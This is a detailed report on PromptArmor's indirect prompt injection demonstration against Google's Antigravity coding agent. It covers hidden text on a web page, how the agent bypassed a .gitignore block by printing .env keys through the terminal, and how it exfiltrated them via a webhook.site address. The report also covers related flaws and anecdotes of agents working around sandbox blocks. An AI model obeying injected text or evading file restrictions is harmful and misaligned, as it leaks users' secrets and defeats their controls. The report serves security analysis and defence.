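# PromptArmor's Credential-Theft Demonstration Against Google Antigravity (November 2025)

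## What Antigravity is and how hidden text can misdirect an AI agent

Google released its AI coding tool Antigravity in November 2025. Days later, the security firm PromptArmor showed in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data* that text hidden on a web page could make the tool's AI agent collect a developer's secret keys and send them to an attacker. The agent did this while handling an ordinary coding request. The attack was a staged demonstration with no real victim.

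### Antigravity at its launch

Google released Antigravity on 18 November 2025, the same day as its Gemini 3 Pro model. It is an agentic IDE, a code editor whose AI agent can plan work, edit files, run commands and browse the web with limited supervision. In *Google Antigravity*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) identified it as a fork of VS Code, meaning that Google had started from a copy of the code behind Microsoft's free editor. He first took it for another imitation of Cursor, a rival AI editor, but found it more interesting on a closer look. It also had a dashboard for managing agents and a Chrome extension that let an agent operate a browser and test the web application it was building.

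In its announcement for developers, Google (2025) gave the example of an agent that writes a new feature, starts the application from the terminal and checks the result in the browser, "all without synchronous human intervention". The terminal is a text window in which a developer types commands. These commands normally run with the rights of the developer's own account, so they can open any file that the developer can open. For browser work, the main agent starts a second agent, called the browser subagent, to carry out the task. Users have to switch this feature on, but it is one of the product's main attractions. In a training exercise, *Getting started with Spec Driven Development in Antigravity*, Google has learners confirm that "Enable Browser Tools" is on before they build anything.

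The dashboard, which Google calls the Agent Manager, lets a user start several agents on different projects and check on them later. Google expected people to hand over bug fixes and long maintenance jobs and get on with something else, without reading everything the agents did. Google wrote that scrolling through an agent's raw actions is "tedious", so agents produce what it calls Artifacts (task lists, plans, screenshots, browser recordings) that a person can check at a glance. This is a reasonable convenience, but a user may never look at the individual command or web request where something goes wrong.

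Antigravity also has a link to Windsurf, a startup that makes an AI code editor. In July 2025 Google hired Windsurf's chief executive, Varun Mohan, its co-founder Douglas Chen and some of its researchers. Google also agreed to pay $2.4 billion in licence fees for non-exclusive use of some of Windsurf's technology, according to an unnamed source cited in Reuters' *Google hires Windsurf execs in $2.4 billion deal*. It took no stake in the company. Google mentioned neither Windsurf nor VS Code when it announced Antigravity to developers, so outsiders had to infer how much it had reused. Willison noticed that the engineer presenting Google's introductory video had come from Windsurf. Johann Rehberger, the security researcher who wrote Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE*, called the product "basically the outcome of the Windsurf licensing deal".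 He had reported security flaws to Windsurf in May 2025 and found that Antigravity still had them.

### The settings a new user saw

On first launch, Antigravity asked how independently the agent should work. A tutorial from that period, Coding Blocks' *Introduction to Google Antigravity*, walks through the screen. It offered four modes: agent-driven, agent-assisted, review-driven and custom. Google marked "Agent-assisted development" as the recommended one. Each mode was a bundle of two settings, and the more important here is the auto-execution policy, which governs terminal commands. In its documentation page *Agent Modes / Settings*, Google defines the options as follows:

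- Off: the agent never runs a command without asking, except for commands on a list that the user has approved.
- Auto: the agent decides, for each command, whether to ask.
- Turbo: the agent always runs commands without asking, except for those on a list that the user has forbidden.

The other setting, the review policy, does much the same for the agent's plans. Under "Always Proceed" the agent never stops for a review, under "Request Review" it always does, and under "Agent Decides" it makes the choice itself. PromptArmor's testers clicked "next" through the onboarding screens and so ran their attack with Auto and Agent Decides, the combination that a developer in a hurry would also have ended up with. (In a later tutorial, *Getting Started with Antigravity IDE*, Google tells users to pick review-driven development instead.)

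Another default setting limited the agent to files in the open project, which Antigravity calls the workspace, and in the application's own data folder. Google warned that widening this access "could expose local secret or sensitive data to the Agent". The limit does not protect secrets inside the project folder, where many developers keep them.

### Indirect prompt injection

All of this would worry security researchers much less if an agent took instructions only from its user, but current language models cannot guarantee that. A model receives its input as one long sequence of tokens, which are words and fragments of words. The sequence contains the developer's standing instructions, the user's request and whatever the agent has since fetched, such as the text of a web page. Developers can label these parts and train a model to take the labels into account, but the labels only influence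 the model's output and do not block anything. Willison (2025) writes in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* that models are useful because they "follow instructions in content", and that they will follow instructions from a stranger as well as from their operator.

Indirect prompt injection exploits this weakness. An attacker plants instructions in content that an AI system will read, and the system follows them as if its user had given them. The attacker doesn't need access to the victim's computer or account. In an early study, *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake and colleagues (2023) put an instruction in the middle of a full Wikipedia article. It directed a search application running on GPT-4 to look up a particular phrase, and the search result contained the rest of the attack. The attack also worked when they encoded their instructions in Base64, which looks like random characters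 to a human reader. A page that contains an attack can therefore look harmless to the person who recommends it to an agent. PromptArmor used a simpler method and hid its instructions in one-point type.

Willison, who coined the term "prompt injection", complains that people confuse it with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to persuade a model to produce something its maker has forbidden. A developer who confuses the two may dismiss prompt injection as merely an embarrassment for the model's maker. In indirect prompt injection, the user is the victim and has usually made an innocent request.

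He took the name from SQL injection, an older attack on databases, and the comparison is useful mainly for showing how the two attacks differ. Programs use SQL to send commands to a database. Suppose a website looks up customers by pasting whatever a visitor types into the middle of an SQL command. A visitor who types a piece of SQL instead of a surname can then make the database run it. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it and supplies the surname separately as the value for the blank. The database fixes the structure of the command without using the value, so it treats whatever the visitor types as a name to search for, not as part of the command.

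Language models have no equivalent of that blank. In December 2025, David C's *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, argued that the resemblance between the two attacks could lead developers to choose the wrong defences, because current models enforce no security boundary between instructions and data. A summary of the article, AppSec Adventures' *Why Prompt Injection is Fundamentally Different and More Dangerous Than SQL Injection* (2025), highlights its description of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase adapts "confused deputy", an old computer security term for a program that is tricked into using its legitimate powers for someone who lacks them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C advised concentrating on limiting the damage,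 since developers may never fully eliminate the weakness.

Experiments from the month before Antigravity's launch support that pessimism. Willison (2025), in *New prompt injection papers*, discusses a paper by Milad Nasr and thirteen co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *The Attacker Moves Second* tested 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking, most of which had reported attack success rates near zero. Attacks that could be repeatedly adjusted succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. A group of 500 human attackers, competing for a $20,000 prize fund, beat all 12. These attackers could try many times, so a single planted web page will fail more often. But an attacker can test a page on their own copy of a product until it works before publishing it.

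Under the Auto setting, the model that reads the poisoned page also decides whether a command needs a human's approval. An injection that changes the agent's actions may therefore also affect whether it asks for that approval.

### Where keys are kept and how an address can leak them

Programs often need passwords and access keys, for instance to reach a database or a paid cloud service. Developers commonly keep these in a .env file, a plain text file in the project folder, rather than in the code itself. They usually add the file's name to .gitignore, a list of files that the version-control program Git leaves out of the code a team shares or publishes. The list stops a developer from uploading the keys by accident, but it does not encrypt or lock the .env file, and any program running under the developer's account can still read it.

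Antigravity also used the list to restrict which files its agent could read. With the setting for .gitignore access at its default, "Off", the agent's built-in file-reading tool could not open the listed files. However, the agent could also read files by running terminal commands, and it bypassed the restriction this way in PromptArmor's test.

After an agent reads a key, the attacker still has to receive it. Sending private data out of a system to someone who should not have it is called exfiltration, and opening a web address is enough to do it. In the invented address `collector.example/guide?key=FAKE-KEY-1234`, the part before the slash identifies the server to contact. The part after the question mark is extra information for that server, which shops and search engines routinely use to send a product number or search term. When a browser opens the address, it sends the server the full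 request, including `FAKE-KEY-1234`. Most servers log the requests they receive, so whoever runs collector.example can then read the key in the log. This works even if the page is blank or does not exist. Encrypting the connection does not prevent the theft, because the attacker's server is the intended recipient.

A tool that seems only to read the web can also send data out, because nobody has to fill in a form or attach a file. Willison makes the same point about any tool that can load an image, call an online service, or even show a link for the user to click. Antigravity's main barrier at this stage was its Browser URL Allowlist, a list of the sites the browser subagent may visit. Such a list protects the user only if no site on it will collect data for a stranger.

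### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb for judging this kind of risk predated Antigravity. Willison published the first, the "lethal trifecta", in June 2025. An agent has the trifecta if it can access private data, is exposed to untrusted content, and can communicate externally in a way that could leak that data. He argued that an attacker can easily trick such an agent into fetching the data and sending it out. He listed more than a dozen products in which researchers had demonstrated such attacks since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and GitHub Copilot Chat. The vendors had promptly fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities, usually by blocking the specific route used to leak the data rather than by making the model harder to fool.

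Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) came out on 31 October, eighteen days before Antigravity. It acknowledges a debt to Willison and to a similarly named rule of the Chromium browser project. Until someone can reliably detect and refuse prompt injection, Meta proposed, an agent should have no more than two of these properties within a session:

- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs;
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data;
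- [C] it can change state or communicate externally.

The rule resembles the trifecta, but property C is broader because it includes changing state, for example by deleting files or making a payment. The trifecta covers only data theft, a limitation Willison conceded when he welcomed Meta's version. Willison tells people who assemble their own sets of tools to avoid the trifecta altogether, whereas Meta accepts that some tasks need all three properties and requires supervision for them, through human approval "or another reliable means of validation".

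Willison soon added a passage to *New prompt injection papers* objecting to Meta's diagram, which labelled the combination of untrustworthy inputs and the power to change state as "safe". He argued that this combination can do harm even when no private data is involved. Meta reworded the diagram. Its article had already cautioned that meeting the rule is not sufficient protection because, for example, a user may approve a warning without reading it.

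Antigravity, with its browser tools on, had all three properties by design. It read web pages, worked among a developer's private files, and could run commands and open web addresses. Meta's examples suggest that a more cautious design would limit one of them. Its hypothetical coding agent may access and change production systems, but it works only on material that has passed a filter for trusted authors. Its travel assistant may search the open web and use private details, but it may not visit addresses it has constructed itself, a restriction that would have blocked the kind of leak described above.

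Failing that, the rule calls for supervision, but Antigravity's recommended settings let the agent decide when supervision was needed. Users could choose stricter settings, but these are poorly suited to the Agent Manager because people who run several agents in the background do not want to approve each command. Meta had said its rule did not handle this case well, describing it as "a background process where human-in-the-loop is disruptive or ineffective".

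## How the attack worked and why the safeguards failed

### From the guide to the attacker's log

In PromptArmor's scenario, a developer wants to connect an application to Oracle ERP, a suite of business software for accounting and purchasing. The developer has found an implementation guide for one of Oracle ERP's new AI features on a page called the Oracle Appreciators Blog, and gives Antigravity the address and asks for help. Antigravity's main agent, running on Google's Gemini model, opens the page. About halfway through the guide is a passage in one-point type, which a person skimming the page would probably miss but the agent receives like any other text.

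The hidden passage described a fictitious online tool that would supposedly help the developer understand the integration, and it listed what the agent had to send there. In the condensed version that Willison published, the list includes a short project summary, a few code excerpts and the developer's access keys for Amazon Web Services (AWS), a cloud provider. The passage also gave a technical-sounding reason for needing the keys. The theft therefore looked like part of the developer's request, which makes it harder to detect than an instruction that plainly contradicts that request.

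The agent read the project's code and then tried to open the .env file, where the developer kept the keys. The developer had listed this file in .gitignore, so Antigravity's default setting blocked the attempt. PromptArmor captured the agent's reasoning, which is the text the model generates before it acts. In the passage Willison quotes, the agent wrote that two of its built-in tools had "hit a dead end due to gitignore restrictions" and then, "I've realized run_command might work, as it operates at the shell level." The run_command tool executes terminal commands, and the shell is the program that interprets them. The agent then ran `cat`, which prints a file's contents, and the keys appeared in the terminal output.

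A model's written reasoning does not always reliably explain its actions, but here the agent's next action matched its reasoning. The agent had correctly worked out that the restriction applied only to its file-reading tools, so it could still read the file another way. It treated the block as an obstacle to the task, and nothing in its recorded reasoning suggests that it considered whether the developer might want the file left alone.

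Some programmers had seen similar behaviour with no attacker involved. On Hacker News, one user discussing the demonstration said that Gemini CLI, Google's terminal-based coding agent, would not read a folder listed in .gitignore but then suggested a command to read it. Another recalled that OpenAI's Codex used to report that its sandbox prevented it from running a test, then change some obscure settings and run the test anyway. These are only anecdotes, but they suggest that the workaround came from the agent's usual tendency to keep trying when blocked, and that the attacker only had to give it a task that required the file.

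After obtaining the keys, the agent ran a short Python script to encode them and the code excerpts for use in a web address, which cannot contain spaces or certain other characters. It attached the result to a webhook.site address that the attacker was monitoring, then started the browser subagent and had it open the address. The attacker could then read the AWS keys and the private code in the site's log.

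### The conditions of the test

PromptArmor staged this run with its own poisoned page and reported neither the number of attempts nor a success rate, so the demonstration shows that the attack could work on the recommended settings, but not how often it would. A Hacker News commenter pointed out that this is a general difficulty with prompt injection. A researcher can publish steps that reproduce an ordinary software flaw on a particular version, and anyone can repeat them later to check the repair. Because a language model's output can vary between runs, failing to reproduce the attack would not prove that Google had fixed anything.

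Johann Rehberger, who wrote the Embrace The Red article, provided some corroboration in the same Hacker News thread. He wrote that he had reported the same vulnerability to Google a week earlier and had also used webhook.site. He gave no success rate either, but a single lucky run is a less likely explanation if two researchers found the same route separately.

The attack also required the user to have set up the browser tools. PromptArmor mentioned three other exfiltration vulnerabilities that did not require them, but gave no details that would let a reader judge their severity. Willison wondered whether the agent could have used curl, a terminal program that fetches web addresses, instead of the browser. That seems plausible, since the agent already had the keys in its terminal, but PromptArmor did not test it in its demonstration. The firm described the attack only with Gemini, although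 Google also offered Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS in Antigravity at launch.

Another commenter on Hacker News thought that such demonstrations "cheat a bit" because the user directs the agent to the attacker's page, and that a more realistic attack would catch a user who had asked for something else. Someone replied that nobody inspects the code of every page before giving it to an agent, and that any site where strangers can post text carries the same danger. The objection is fair about how often the attack would happen, since the attacker has to get a developer to choose the poisoned guide. It matters less for the safeguards, which had to deal with the hidden text however it arrived.

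PromptArmor sells continuous monitoring of the risks in other companies' AI products, and its article ends with an advertisement for that service. This commercial interest is a reason for some caution about its choice of example and its tone. However, other users could check the settings and the allowlist entry that the attack relied on, because both were in the product.

### Five safeguards

Antigravity had several safeguards that might have interrupted the attack. The table covers the settings PromptArmor used and the possibility that the developer would notice the attack.

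| Safeguard | Purpose | Why it failed | A change that would have broken this chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| .gitignore restriction | Keep the agent out of files such as .env | It covered the file-reading tools but not the terminal | Block the listed files for every program the agent starts |
| Auto-execution policy, on Auto | Prevent harmful terminal commands | The agent decided which commands needed approval | Ask every time, provided the user rejects the command that reads .env |
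| Plan review, on Agent Decides | Let the user correct the agent's plan | The agent decided whether to ask for a review | Require a review after the agent reads the guide, showing what it will send and where |
| Browser URL Allowlist | Keep the browser subagent off untrusted sites | The default list included webhook.site | Remove the entry, provided the user refuses the prompt that then appears |
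| A user watching | Catch whatever the settings miss | Google designed the agents to work in the background | Pause for approval before the browser opens any outside address |

Several of these changes still depend on a person making the right choice. Blocking every program from accessing the file avoids this problem, but it is harder to do well than it sounds.

### Keeping the agent out of a file

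Google acknowledged in its list of known issues, as Willison quoted it on Hacker News, that the agent was "cautious" with sensitive files but that "there's no enforcement". One programmer in the thread could not see why enforcement was difficult. He argued that a coding agent only needs to read, list, edit and search files, so Google could have provided those four tools and withheld the terminal. Willison answered that agents with a terminal are far more useful, because they can run the code they write and see whether it works. But any code the agent runs can also read files, so forbidding `cat` would accomplish little, since the agent could open the .env file with a few lines of Python. An effective block has to apply at the operating-system level, to the terminal and everything the agent starts from it.

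Google later offered an optional terminal sandbox, a restricted environment for commands, that did roughly this. In a post on Google's developer forum, *Sandboxed terminal looses ability to use venv/node_modules (or anything in .gitignore)*, UglyBagOfMostlyWater reported that the sandbox denied commands access to everything listed in the project's main .gitignore file. This would have stopped the agent from printing the keys, but it also blocked a lot of legitimate work, because developers use .gitignore for anything that does not belong in the shared code, including logs and installed libraries. In the reported case, the agent could not start Python because the project's copy was in a listed folder.

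The user UglyBagOfMostlyWater found that developers could get around the problem by disabling entries in .gitignore between uploads, or by moving them into separate .gitignore files in subfolders, which the sandbox did not check. Either workaround would leave any secret files covered by those entries unprotected. A second user tried a workaround but still could not run some testing tools, so they ran the tests by hand and pasted the results back to the agent. Developers are likely to switch off a safeguard that disrupts their work this much. A separate list of secret files would probably be more practical than .gitignore, which Git users maintain for another purpose.

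The terminal policy could also have stopped the theft before the commands ran. Under Auto, however, the agent had to recognise the danger itself, and the commands looked ordinary because developers often print files and encode text. Rehberger, writing on Embrace The Red, compared relying on the agent's judgement to "rolling a dice". In his tests, models often refused to download and run a remote script, though he eventually found tricks that worked on both Gemini 3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. He regards such refusals as "suggestions, and not a security boundary". The commands in PromptArmor's demonstration looked less malicious than downloading and running a remote script.

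With the policy set to Off, Antigravity would normally have asked the developer before printing the .env file. An attentive developer might have rejected the command, but might also have assumed that the agent needed to check the project's configuration for the Oracle work. According to Google's documentation, on Unix shells, the kind used on Mac and Linux, an entry in the list of pre-approved commands matches any command that begins with the same words. A developer who had approved `cat` to avoid repeated prompts would therefore have approved `cat .env` too. Adding `cat` to the list of forbidden commands would not block the many other programs that can print a file.

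### Reviewing the plan and watching the agent

Plan review works best when the agent knows from the start what it will do. In this attack, the agent learned of the fictitious tool only when it read the guide, so a plan written earlier could not have mentioned it. A later plan might have presented the tool as a helpful extra. To stop the theft, the developer would have needed to see that the agent intended to send AWS keys to an outside site.

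Even the strictest review setting, "Request Review", had a limitation. According to Google's documentation, it makes the agent stop after asking for a review of an implementation plan, but in "Fast" mode, which is meant for small jobs, the agent carries out the task without planning first. On Embrace The Red, Rehberger recommended planning and more extensive reasoning because they made models more resistant to injection, but he warned that they would not fully prevent it.

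PromptArmor conceded that a user watching the agent's chat could plausibly have spotted the attack and stopped it. The agent mentioned the blocked file and the workaround in its reasoning, and its instructions to the subagent contained the suspicious address. But PromptArmor expected most agents in the Agent Manager to run without the user's direct attention at any given moment, and found it "extremely implausible" that users would review every action. The screenshots and recordings among an agent's Artifacts could reveal the theft only afterwards.

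TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google’s Antigravity into stealing your secrets* advised developers to require manual approval for all terminal commands and browser actions. This would have given them several chances to stop the attack, but it would also have removed much of the reason for using an agent. One Hacker News user complained that tools that ask about "every single thing" are "basically useless", and preferred to confine the agent to a sandbox with no outside access and include any documentation it needed in the project.

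### The allowlist and webhook.site

Google's *Allowlist / Denylist* describes two checks on the browser. A denylist on Google's servers blocks dangerous sites, and the browser also denies access if it cannot reach the server. The allowlist is a text file on the user's computer. When the browser tries to open a site that is not on the allowlist, Antigravity shows the user a prompt with an "always allow" button. During onboarding, users could let Antigravity fill the allowlist with default sites, which in November 2025 included webhook.site.

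Webhook.site lets anyone create a web address and see every request sent to it. Developers use such services to test webhooks, the automatic messages that one online service sends to another, which may be why Google included the site on the allowlist. Because the site has a legitimate purpose, a denylist of malicious sites would not necessarily catch it. But an attacker can use its request log to collect stolen data without running a server. Since the site was on the allowlist, the browser subagent could open the attacker's address without first asking the user to trust the site.

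TechTalks recommended removing the entry. This would have disrupted PromptArmor's attack chain, but an attacker could look for another site on the list that accepts data from strangers. PromptArmor's *What domains should I add to my allowlist?* (2026) suggests checking whether a service gives users their own addresses and lets them monitor the traffic, as webhook.site does. It also warns about services where an attacker's own account or form can receive the data, which include some of the sites a coding agent is most likely to need. Anyone can publish on GitHub or on npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages, and an attacker can set up a form on Google Docs. An entry that covers every address under Amazon's cloud domain also allows traffic to any attacker who rents space there.

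Barring the agent from visiting URLs it constructed itself, as in Meta's travel-assistant example, would have blocked this attack even with webhook.site on the allowlist. Antigravity would need an exception for applications running on the developer's own computer, since opening and testing them is a main use of the browser tools.

### Applying the Rule of Two

PromptArmor's attack chain used all three properties in Meta's Rule of Two: untrustworthy input (A), private data (B) and external communication (C). A commenter on Hacker News initially argued that the attack needed only A and B, because opening a web address changes nothing that the model has access to. If he had been right, the rule would have permitted the attack. He withdrew the objection after noticing that C covers external communication as well as changes of state, which an earlier comment's summary of the rule had left out.

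Property A would have been hard to remove here. The developer chose the guide, so a filter that trusted whatever the user supplied would have let it through. A filter that accepted only known authors would have blocked the poisoned guide, but also much of the documentation that developers look up online.

An agent can also have the properties at different times. Meta suggests starting it with internet access but no private data, then making a one-way switch that gives it the private data and removes its ability to communicate. Antigravity's agent could have read the Oracle guide first, then lost its outside connections in both the terminal and the browser before opening the project. The hidden instructions would still have been in its context and might have led it to damage the code, but it could not have sent the keys to webhook.site. However, it also could not have tested the finished integration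 against Oracle's live service.

Developers could also limit property B themselves. On Hacker News, Willison recommended coding agents that run on a provider's remote machines, where a leak can expose only the code and credentials the user chose to supply. For agents that can see AWS keys, he advised using keys for non-production accounts with strict spending limits. An attacker could do much less with such a key, although the same request could still leak the developer's private code.

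## How Google classified the risk and what it changed

Google did not dispute that hidden text could make Antigravity's agent leak data. As PromptArmor acknowledged, Google warned users about data exfiltration when they first opened the program. When they opened a project, it also warned that the agent might "take unsafe actions based on the files' content" and that they might lose data or have it stolen. *Forced Descent* (2025), the AI security firm Mindgard's account of another flaw in Antigravity, reproduces this second warning. Antigravity then asked whether the user trusted the project's authors. If the user answered no, the agent never finished loading. VS Code, where the question comes from, lets users who answer no keep doing most of their work. Antigravity users had to answer yes to use the product's main features, so that answer is poor evidence that they had weighed the risk.

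### The known-issues page

Researchers began sending Google reports about Antigravity on the day it launched. Google soon published a list of known issues on Bug Hunters, its site for people who look for flaws in its products. Rehberger guessed on Embrace The Red that the launch had caught Google's security team "a bit off guard". Google told the press that it took security issues "very seriously" and would publish known issues while it worked on fixes. Google pays a bug bounty only for the first report of a technical flaw and treats anything on the list as already reported, so researchers can't earn a bounty by reporting a listed issue.

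Mindgard copied out the two entries. In the first, on data exfiltration through indirect prompt injection, Google conceded that untrusted content, including source code, could lead the agent to leak files from the user's computer. In the second, on code execution, Google wrote that the same kind of content could make the agent run terminal commands if the auto-execution policy was set to Auto or Turbo. It asked anyone who achieved this with the policy set to Off to "please file a report".

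In both entries, Google placed the "browser-use agent" out of scope. This makes it hard to tell whether Google had acknowledged PromptArmor's attack, which ended with the browser subagent opening the attacker's address. Willison read the page the opposite way, writing that Google listed attacks "through the browser agent" as known issues that it was working to fix. He and Mindgard both published on 25 November, so they probably saw much the same text.

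Most of the attack fits the entries on either reading. The hidden passage misled the main agent, which both entries cover, and that agent printed the .env file with a terminal command under the Auto setting. It is unclear whether the entries also cover the data leaving through the browser. Google did not explain the browser exclusion, but it had set a similar limit around the Off setting and asked for reports of anything beyond it. If the browser exclusion worked the same way, Google would have treated a leak through the subagent as a new issue. But the subagent only opened an address that the main agent had supplied, so one could describe the whole attack as a compromise of the main agent.

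Google also broadened the exfiltration entry during that first week, as Mindgard found on 25 November by comparing screenshots. The earlier version mentioned only leaks through Markdown, a formatting language that lets an agent display an image from a web address. The new version listed "multiple vectors like Markdown, tool invocation, etc." and added that data could leak "by other means". Antigravity's agent starts the browser subagent by invoking a tool, so PromptArmor's attack fits the new wording much better, unless the exclusion rules it out.

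Mindgard complained that Google had made the change "in stealth" while a dispute about the page was still open. Google may only have been improving a hastily written page as more reports arrived. A dated note of the change would still have helped researchers, who were using the page to decide whether a flaw was worth reporting.

### Publishing without private notice

Security researchers usually report a flaw to the vendor privately and allow time for a fix before publishing, a practice called responsible disclosure. PromptArmor skipped this step because, it said, Google had already indicated that it knew about the exfiltration risks the attack illustrated. PromptArmor showed Antigravity's first-launch warning as evidence.

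The reason is fairly sound for the general weakness. In the week before PromptArmor's article appeared, Google had rejected at least two other reports of prompt injection in Antigravity as known or intended behaviour. Google would probably have given another private report the same answer, while users kept accepting the recommended settings.

The argument is less convincing for the allowlist. The known-issues entries did not mention webhook.site, and Google could have deleted that site from the default list without solving prompt injection. A short private notice about it might have protected some users before the method became public. Google may already have had such a notice, since Rehberger's earlier report also used the site, but PromptArmor gave no sign of knowing this. Rehberger took a middle course by reporting his findings to Google first, publishing soon afterwards, and leaving the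 exploit text out of his article.

### How Google handled other reports

One of the reports Google rejected came from a researcher who posts as p1njc70r. It described the image method listed on the known-issues page, which leaks a secret by putting it in the URL of a displayed image. According to the post Willison quotes, Google was aware of the issue and marked the report as intended behaviour.

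Adam Swanda, another researcher, received much the same answer for a different flaw. His account appears in the AI Incident Database's *Indirect Prompt Injection in AI IDEs* (2025). On Antigravity's launch day, he extracted part of its system prompt, the instructions Google gives the model. Google had reserved a tag for messages from the application and told the model to obey these messages without mentioning them to the user. But Antigravity did not remove the tag from web pages it fetched, so anyone who wrote a page could put instructions inside it. Swanda's injection succeeded every time with the tag and less often without it.

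Swanda reported this on 19 November, and the next day Google sent him a link to the known issue about data exfiltration. He pointed out that his test instead made the agent write a file, which the user still had to accept, but he could understand a decision to treat every harmful injection as the same underlying risk. That decision can hide a problem that has an ordinary fix. Google had no way to make the model immune to prompt injection, but a few lines of conventional code could have stripped the tag from incoming pages.

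Mindgard had a stronger claim that its finding did not belong on the list. A project folder can contain rules for the agent, and Google's system prompt included an instruction to follow such rules without exception. Mindgard found that rules in a malicious project could make the agent replace one of Antigravity's configuration files, which sits outside the project and can contain commands. Antigravity then ran the attacker's command each time it started, whether or not the user had opened a project. Uninstalling and reinstalling the program did not remove this backdoor. The attack worked with the auto-execution policy on Off, and with a setting that should have blocked the agent's access to files outside the project.

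Mindgard reported the backdoor on 19 November. Google closed the report two days later as "Won't Fix (Intended Behavior)", saying "we already know about this issue". Mindgard objected the same day, and Google reopened the report. Late on 25 November, after Mindgard had published, Google wrote that it had filed a bug with the product team, which would decide whether a fix was necessary. It initially judged the flaw "not severe enough to qualify for a reward", though a panel would look again. Mindgard's disclosure record, *Google Antigravity IDE Persistent Code Execution* (2025), lists dates for discovery, report and publication but none for a fix.

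The initial closure of the report is hard to reconcile with Google's own request for reports of code execution with the policy set to Off. Mindgard denied that this was prompt injection, because the agent was following rules it was designed to trust. That seems too strong, since a developer who downloads a stranger's project also receives that stranger's instructions, whatever folder they are in. But the lasting damage came from conventional parts of the program, which ignored a file restriction and ran commands from a configuration file every time the program started.

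In *The Space Race*, Magid and Kupchik (2026) of Lumia Security describe two ways to steal a user's authentication token, the string of characters that identifies the user to Google's AI service. Neither attack depends on injected text. On Macs, Antigravity exposed a page containing the token to other devices on the network. Google paid a bounty for that report and fixed the flaw in January 2026. The researchers could also extract the token from the memory of a running Antigravity process. Google dismissed that report under a policy of ignoring attacks that work only from the victim's own machine.

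*Prompt Injection leads to RCE and Sandbox Escape in Antigravity* (Lisichkin, 2026), written for the firm Pillar Security, describes a flaw that did involve injected text. The agent's file-search tool passed search terms to another program without checking them, and that program could interpret a specially written term as an instruction to run a file. Hidden text in a downloaded source file could therefore turn a search into code execution. The attack worked even in Secure Mode, the strict setting that Google had added in December, because Antigravity applied that mode's limits to terminal commands but classed the search as a built-in tool.

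According to Lisichkin's timeline, Google received the report on 7 January 2026, a day later than the date in CyberScoop's *Vuln in Google's Antigravity AI agent manager could escape sandbox* (2026). Google accepted the report on 24 January, marked the flaw as fixed on 28 February and awarded a bounty on 26 March. It therefore knew about a flaw in the product's strictest setting for at least seven weeks before marking it as fixed.

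These outcomes suggest that Google treated ordinary software faults differently from the model's tendency to obey injected text, but not consistently. Pillar's attack began with an injection, yet Google paid for the report, presumably because there was a specific defect to repair. The repair is to make the program treat the search term only as a search term, much as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection. But Google rejected Swanda's report, which also identified a specific defect, and the report of a token stolen from memory, which involved no injection. Timing may also matter, since the first rejections date from a hectic launch week and Pillar's report arrived in January. All these accounts come from researchers who chose to publish, so they may not be typical of the reports Google receives.

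Another possible explanation is that Google acted when an attack bypassed a limit Google claimed to enforce. Pillar's attack got past Secure Mode, and the Mac flaw gave outsiders on the network access to a user's token. Mindgard's attack got past several settings, and Google eventually sent it to the product team. PromptArmor's attack is harder to place. The agent got round the .gitignore setting, but Google had openly admitted that nothing enforced the agent's caution with sensitive files, and the allowlist worked as Google had configured it.

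### Changes to the product up to November 2026

On 8 December 2025, about three weeks after the launch, Google added Secure Mode, an optional setting that required a human to review the agent's actions. Google renamed it strict mode in February 2026. In April, CyberScoop reported that it also ran commands in a sandbox, limited network access and prevented the agent from writing outside the project folder. The setting would have given developers a chance to reject the steps that the agent took without approval in PromptArmor's demonstration, but it would not have been on under the recommended settings, which PromptArmor's testers used.

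Google released the terminal sandbox between January and March 2026, first on macOS and then on Linux. It limited which files and network connections the agent's commands could use. In *Antigravity's new Terminal Sandboxing is here*, DeepakNess quotes Google's documentation from the macOS stage, which described the sandbox as "disabled by default" but added that this might change. DeepakNess welcomed the feature, then switched it off because it kept asking him to run the same repair command. Strict mode turned the sandbox on automatically and blocked network access for the commands inside it.

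The limit on files would have mattered more against PromptArmor's attack than the limit on the network. The agent sent the keys through the browser subagent, which is separate from the terminal, so blocking the terminal's connections would not by itself have stopped the agent from sending them. But according to UglyBagOfMostlyWater, the sandbox kept commands from accessing files listed in the project's main .gitignore file, and PromptArmor's test project listed its .env file there.

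In May 2026, Google split Antigravity into a desktop application for managing agents, called Antigravity 2.0, a command-line version, and the Antigravity IDE. The IDE is the editor that PromptArmor had tested, and it continued with its own version numbers. A safeguard in one of these products may therefore be missing from the others.

Google changed the command-line version's permissions in several releases. Version 1.0.9 tightened the matching of approved commands to prevent sandbox escapes. Version 1.1.0 made the agent pause by default before writing to a file and show the user the proposed change. This protects code from unwanted edits but does not stop an agent from stealing keys, which requires only reading files and sending data. Version 1.1.11 fixed a bug that had let commands run without approval, even in strict mode or in the mode that was supposed to request a review. Like Pillar's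 finding, this bug meant that users could choose a cautious setting and still not get its protection.

Version 2.1.1 of Antigravity, released on 22 June 2026, also made the agent ask before opening certain sensitive folders, but only in strict mode, according to a reply in the forum thread *Ah, did you change how the AI responds to security verifications?* Erick_Joseph had started the thread to complain that Gemini would no longer run a security check on his own code. It is not clear that the new restriction was the cause, but the complaint shows that users can mistake a safeguard for a malfunction.

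Google later made permissions easier to reach in the desktop application. Releasebot's *Antigravity Updates & Release Notes* (2026), a collection of Google's release summaries, lists a permissions picker beside the message box under 12 October. By 9 November, Google had also finished introducing remote agents, which run in the cloud. These could limit what an injected instruction can reach on a developer's own computer, but they do not protect keys the developer gives them. The newest release in the collection, version 2.31.0 of 9 November, asks for approval before the browser agent downloads a file. This approval would not have interrupted PromptArmor's attack, which sent data out by opening a web address.

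It is unclear whether Google removed webhook.site from the default allowlist. Google does not name the default sites in its documentation of the list. The summaries that Releasebot collected from October and November 2026 do not mention the removal, but for most releases they give only a count of the smaller fixes. Users can check their own installation by opening the allowlist file.

### Whether a warning was enough

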